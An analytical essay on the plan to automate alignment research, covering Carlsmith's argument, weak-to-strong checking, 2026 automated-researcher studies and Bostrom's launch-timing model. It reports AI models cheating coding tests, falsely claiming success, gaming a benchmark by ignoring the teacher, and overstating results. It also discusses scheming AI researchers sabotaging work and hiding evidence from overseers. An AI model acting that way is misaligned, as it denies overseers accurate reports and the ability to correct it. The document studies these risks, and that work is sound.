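A cure that AI may invent in 2035 protects nobody before then. Suppose a vaccine halves the risk from each contact, and people respond by having 25% more contacts. Their total risk still falls by about 38%. If, without a vaccine, they have 25% more contacts because they have heard that AI will soon cure the disease, their risk rises by 25%.

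People will probably respond less to the promise of a future cure than to a drug they already have. The health studies therefore cannot predict how much people would relax their precautions because of AI, and their reassuring finding, that PrEP's protection against HIV outweighed the added risk, does not apply to AI-made cures. They also provide little evidence about health ministries, which decide how many masks to store and how many factories to keep ready.

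### Official reasons for budget cuts

A government may have many reasons to cut its pandemic budget while AI is improving quickly. To show that the expectation of AI-made cures contributed to the cut, someone would need a budget document, testimony or meeting record in which officials relied on such cures.

In August 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services began cancelling 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million. Its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that these vaccines do not protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money would go to other kinds of vaccine. He did not cite AI.

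Official explanations can be incomplete, but what an agency chooses to cut is also evidence of its reasons. An agency that expected AI to design its vaccines would have the most reason to cut spending on the search for new ones, and the least reason to give up the means of producing them quickly. mRNA factories can switch to a different vaccine faster than most older kinds of vaccine plant, so an official who was relying on AI would have wanted to keep that technology.

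## Leaving alignment research to future AI

A health ministry can test an AI-designed vaccine with methods that doctors already trust, but a company that asks AI to solve alignment has no comparable test, because a large part of the problem is learning to tell whether a powerful system is safe. Even so, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a critical study from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls using AI for alignment research a leading proposal for making superintelligence safe.

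### From OpenAI's team to the plans of 2026

In 2022, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggested that people could build a "minimum viable product", an AI system aligned well enough to help align more capable ones, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. He thought a shortage of researchers was holding the field back, and such a system would let companies use computing power to make progress on alignment. He also found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with a good one.

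OpenAI took up the plan in July 2023. It formed a Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. According to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team aimed to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as a human one and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

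The plan continued after the team disbanded. Anthropic, which Leike joined, wrote in 2026 that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace.

### The argument for automating alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives a detailed defence of the plan. It rests on five premises:

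1. Making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult research, and people may have little time to do it.
2. Human researchers are scarce and slow. If AI speeds up the rest of AI research but not alignment research, safety will fall behind.
3. A system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts is easier to make safe than a superintelligence.
4. People can get such a system to do its best work, and can tell whether the work is good.
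5. Enough of this work, done in time, would solve the rest of the problem.

The second premise would matter less if governments paused AI development for decades, since human researchers could then do the work themselves. Carlsmith doubts that people will manage a pause that long, and thinks it is unwise to count on the problem being easy. He still wants companies to slow down, because a rushed burst of automated research would be extremely dangerous.

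For the third premise, Carlsmith reasons that if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also align a weaker system and then have its help. So aiming for the weaker system first makes sense even for someone confident in human researchers. This argument shows only that building the weaker system safely is no harder than aligning a superintelligence unaided, not that anyone can do it.

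The fifth premise could fail if even a great deal of expert-level research is not enough. In that case, automated research might still produce evidence of the danger, which could help persuade governments to stop.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. People need a reason to trust the AI doing the research before it has finished the work that would show whether they can trust it.

### Sabotage and honest mistakes

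An AI system is scheming if it secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. A scheming AI researcher could sabotage its work or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith describes three ways around this problem. The first systems good enough to do the research may not be schemers, developers may be able to detect and prevent scheming, or they may check the work thoroughly enough to use it even if it comes from a schemer. He finds the third option scary and would rather look for a different plan than depend on it.

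Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the AI systems aren't scheming. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. This training reduces the kinds of mistakes that reviewers catch, but it leaves the ones they miss uncorrected or even rewards them. The remaining errors are therefore the ones people are worst at spotting. AI systems also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers may not know where to look.

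Some errors by today's AI models are easy to find. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Errors are harder to catch in conclusions about what an experiment on a small model implies for a much more capable one.

Combining many sound results can also introduce errors. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be safe or scheming. A safe system passes every test, while a schemer passes each test half the time. If the system passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is scheming drops to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets every schemer pass. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is still about 9%, and a hundred more tests with the same possible flaw would barely lower it. Tests designed by copies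 of one AI model are especially likely to share a flaw.

Scientists make such mistakes too, but later experiments usually expose them. A company that wrongly concludes that a superintelligence is safe may discover the error only after releasing the system, when it is too late to correct the error.

### Using weaker systems to check stronger ones

Supporters of the plan reply that nobody has to trust a superintelligence at the start. People can begin with a system weak enough to test directly. That system helps them study a slightly stronger one, which helps with the next, and so on.

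This lets the process start without anyone having to trust a powerful AI. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. But methods that work on these models may fail on systems more capable than people.

Every safety judgement in the chain also has to be right. If each judgement that the next system is safe has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. At 99% per judgement, it is about 90%. These figures may be too low, because a later system might expose an earlier mistake. But if the mistake was to trust a schemer, that schemer would be helping to judge its successor and would have a reason to hide the evidence.

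Smaller steps make each judgement easier but require more judgements. They also take time, and a company racing its competitors may not want to stop for a careful check at each step.

### Whether checking is easier than inventing

A computer can verify a long mathematical proof that no person could have found. Checking is clearly easier than inventing in a case like this, but alignment research includes several kinds of work. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it:

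- **Improving a score.** Researchers try to reduce, for example, how often a model lies on a fixed set of questions.
- **Ordinary science.** Researchers run experiments, interpret the results and test new predictions.
- **Conceptual research.** Nobody can run a decisive experiment, so people have to judge the argument by thinking about it. Philosophy and forecasts of the distant future are examples.

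He is optimistic about automating the first two, and hopes AI could then do a huge amount of experimental work on better ways to check the third. For example, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems, test whether it also becomes reliable on medium ones, and use the result to predict how reliable it will be on problems too hard for them to grade. The method fails if the model is deliberately misleading them.

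Another approach is to have AI help with the checking, by breaking a question into smaller ones or having two systems debate it. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of untrained people could judge new work in string theory this way, however well it was divided up. He thinks evaluating research at the level of human experts is substantially easier than evaluating a superintelligence's work. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods of this kind have no good way to combine uncertain answers that share the same assumptions.

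*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one kind of checking directly. Experienced safety researchers compared pairs of research proposals written by AI, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final benchmark kept 92 pairs on which the researchers were strongly confident. Human researchers agreed with each other on these pairs an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

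With only 92 pairs, 60% is hard to distinguish from luck. The human experts' judgements matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time without the discussions and the filter for confidence. If experts disagree this much about which project is worth doing, they have no clear standard to train an AI on. But choosing between proposals is harder than checking a finished experiment, so the study does not show that people would fail to recognise a good result.

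Evidence is mixed on whether good behaviour learned in alignment training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the score but did not improve behaviour in separate audits, so a researcher who looked only at the test could have mistaken it for a real improvement.

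Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The interpretability team studies what happens inside AI models, which could in principle reveal a schemer whose work looks flawless. Lindsey reports that fully explaining how a model works has proven difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are more promising, and Anthropic already uses them in its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

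### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

AI already does some alignment research better than people when a score measures success. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people might one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's potential accuracy that the student recovers. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student could reach 80% with perfect teaching, reaching 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap.

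Two human researchers spent seven days refining four known methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, about 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, neither of which they had worked on. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system.

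The agents also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it had the student pick that answer and ignore the teacher. The researchers caught this and disqualified the result. Anthropic says it chose a research problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are messier.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a wider range of problems. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce ten failings in small models, including deception and a tendency to give in to users' mistaken beliefs. For each failing, the agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, while the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. The leading method for each failing also improved the score on the hidden benchmark, and the methods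 chosen for further testing kept their benefits on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents tried to improve their score on only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failings for which the researchers had submitted any. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had an advantage. Each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

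Evidence from AI research in general is mixed. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by the computing power for experiments needed to reach the expert's score. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have improved at a steady pace, doubling every 14.6 months. The researchers also chose the eight problems, so the test did not measure whether a model can find a question worth asking.

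In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

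The models in Epoch AI's test also overstated their results in their write-ups. This is a more serious problem for the plan than their low scores, which may rise quickly. Epoch AI could check each claim against a known human result, but a company that asks AI for a new alignment method has no such result to check against. An exaggerated report could therefore lead the company to stop work too early.

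Even if an AI became better at research, that would not establish whether people can trust it. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR states in its summary that it is not addressing whether the model has particular alignment properties.

### Bostrom's case against a long wait

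If AI cannot yet do alignment research reliably, companies could wait before building superintelligence. Waiting would count as a present effort to reduce risk. But people who expect superintelligence to cure ageing and disease may think that too many people would die during the wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates how long a wait would be best for people alive today.

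The basic model has four inputs:

- Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left to live, which the model treats as a constant death rate of 2.5% a year.
- If superintelligence succeeds, the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there. People then live another 1,400 years on average.
- If it fails, everyone dies at once. The chance of failure today is p.
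- Each year of safety work reduces the remaining risk by a fixed share, g.

If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch would increase average life expectancy as long as the risk was below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years. Most of the interest is in the choice of date. Average life expectancy is highest if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to:

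(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where r = −ln(1 − g)

Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400). Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety work reduces it by 10% a year. The formula gives a threshold of 18.6%, and the risk would fall to that level in 9.4 years. In the model, about 21% of the people alive today would die during the wait. Average life expectancy would still be about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

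When the risk is 50%, another year of work lowers it by five percentage points while 2.5% of people die, so waiting is worthwhile. When the risk is 10%, another year of work lowers it by only one point, which is less than the 2.5% of people who die during that year. If the risk started at 20%, the best wait would be about eight months.

In Bostrom's first example, a discount rate of 3% lengthens the wait to 11.3 years. In his more detailed version, safety work speeds up sharply once the most advanced systems exist, because researchers can study those systems and use them in their work. The best strategy is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

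This advice depends at least in part on the plan to automate alignment research. If AI helps with safety work but its errors go unnoticed, the estimated risk will fall faster than the real risk. Suppose the planners in the first example believe they are reducing the risk by 10% a year, but the true figure is 5%. When they launch after 9.4 years, they will think the risk is 18.6% when it is actually 31%.

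### Objections to the timing model

The model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which clearly overstates the number of deaths in the first years of a delay and so makes waiting look worse than it is. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Under the formula, with a death rate of 0.8%, it would be best to wait until the risk had fallen to about 6%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best threshold would rise too.

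A larger objection is that the model counts only people alive now, so it gives no weight to the later generations that extinction would prevent from existing. The table extends the first example by adding a value for humanity's survival, relative to the value of 1,400-year lives for everyone alive today. It assumes that future generations lose nothing from a delay and that no other catastrophe ends humanity in the meantime.

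| Value of future generations | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| Equal to that of people alive today | 17 years | 8.3% |
| Ten times as great | 39 years | 0.8% |

Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree by decades about when to launch it. Bostrom acknowledges the restriction, leaves the interests of future generations to later work, and says the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

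In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom publish a case for haste without taking responsibility for it, and he fears that policymakers will use the results anyway. He also objects that the model measures how long and how well people live, and mostly ignores what they want. Many people care about the future of humanity, and Häggström expects few would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives, but argues that old people's wishes for their grandchildren and young people's wishes for their grandparents roughly cancel out.

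Häggström's last complaint is about consent. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, but a patient can refuse surgery, while nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree to the launch. Even if all its numbers were right, the model could not provide that agreement, because it calculates what would benefit people on average, not who is entitled to take the risk for them.

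These objections don't refute Bostrom's strongest point, which is that delaying superintelligence would lose any lives it would have saved in the meantime. A case for waiting should count those lives. But the expected cures justify accepting a high risk only for someone who gives little weight to future generations and to the wishes of the people at risk.

### Whether the plan has reduced human safety work

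Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that talk of handing alignment research to AI will make people complacent and hide how much work they still have to do. He also accepts that companies could use the plan as cover for dangerous development. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that a handover to nearly human-level systems might go well at first, making it easy to relax just before the harder problems began.

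Spending so far gives little sign that funders are leaving alignment research to future AI. Coefficient Giving has rapidly increased its grants for AI safety since 2024, and it would have had little reason to do so if it were leaving the work to future AI. But the increase doesn't rule out deterrence elsewhere, and the grants might have grown even faster if nobody had expected AI to help.

OpenAI's decision to break up its alignment team is also a poor example of deterrence, although it did end a large commitment to safety research. When he left, Leike said that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. The team needed that computing power to automate alignment research. If OpenAI had cut safety work because it expected to automate that work later, it would have had good reason to protect the team trying to automate it.

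Some changes at Anthropic are better described as a change in the kind of work than as leaving it to future AI. Lindsey's team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The stated reasons are that a full explanation has proven difficult and that other tools are making progress, not that a future AI will complete the work. Chen and colleagues suggest a new division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

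Laboratories will have a financial incentive to move in this direction. In that study, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing power for training, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Replacing people with agents can be justified for research with a reliable score, but the savings don't justify cutting the human work that makes automation safer, such as designing tests that agents cannot cheat. Carlsmith also points out that alignment is a young field with few examples of good research to train an AI on, so people have to produce more of them before they can hand the work over.

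Staff numbers alone would not show which of these was happening. Suppose a laboratory has 100 safety researchers, of whom 60 run experiments and 40 check results:

- It gives most of the experiments to AI and moves 40 people into checking. Human effort has changed but not fallen.
- It gives the experiments to AI and dismisses 40 people. Effort has fallen, and whether this is justified depends on how well the remaining staff can check the AI's work.
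- It keeps all 100 people but cuts the safety testing of its next model from six months to two, because it expects AI to fix any problems later. Staffing and spending look the same, but the laboratory has given up four months of restraint.

The last case would be the hardest to detect from outside and could be the most dangerous. Researchers would need a laboratory's release plans from before and after it began to rely on automated research. They would also need the reasons it recorded for any change, because competition with other companies could shorten the testing just as easily.
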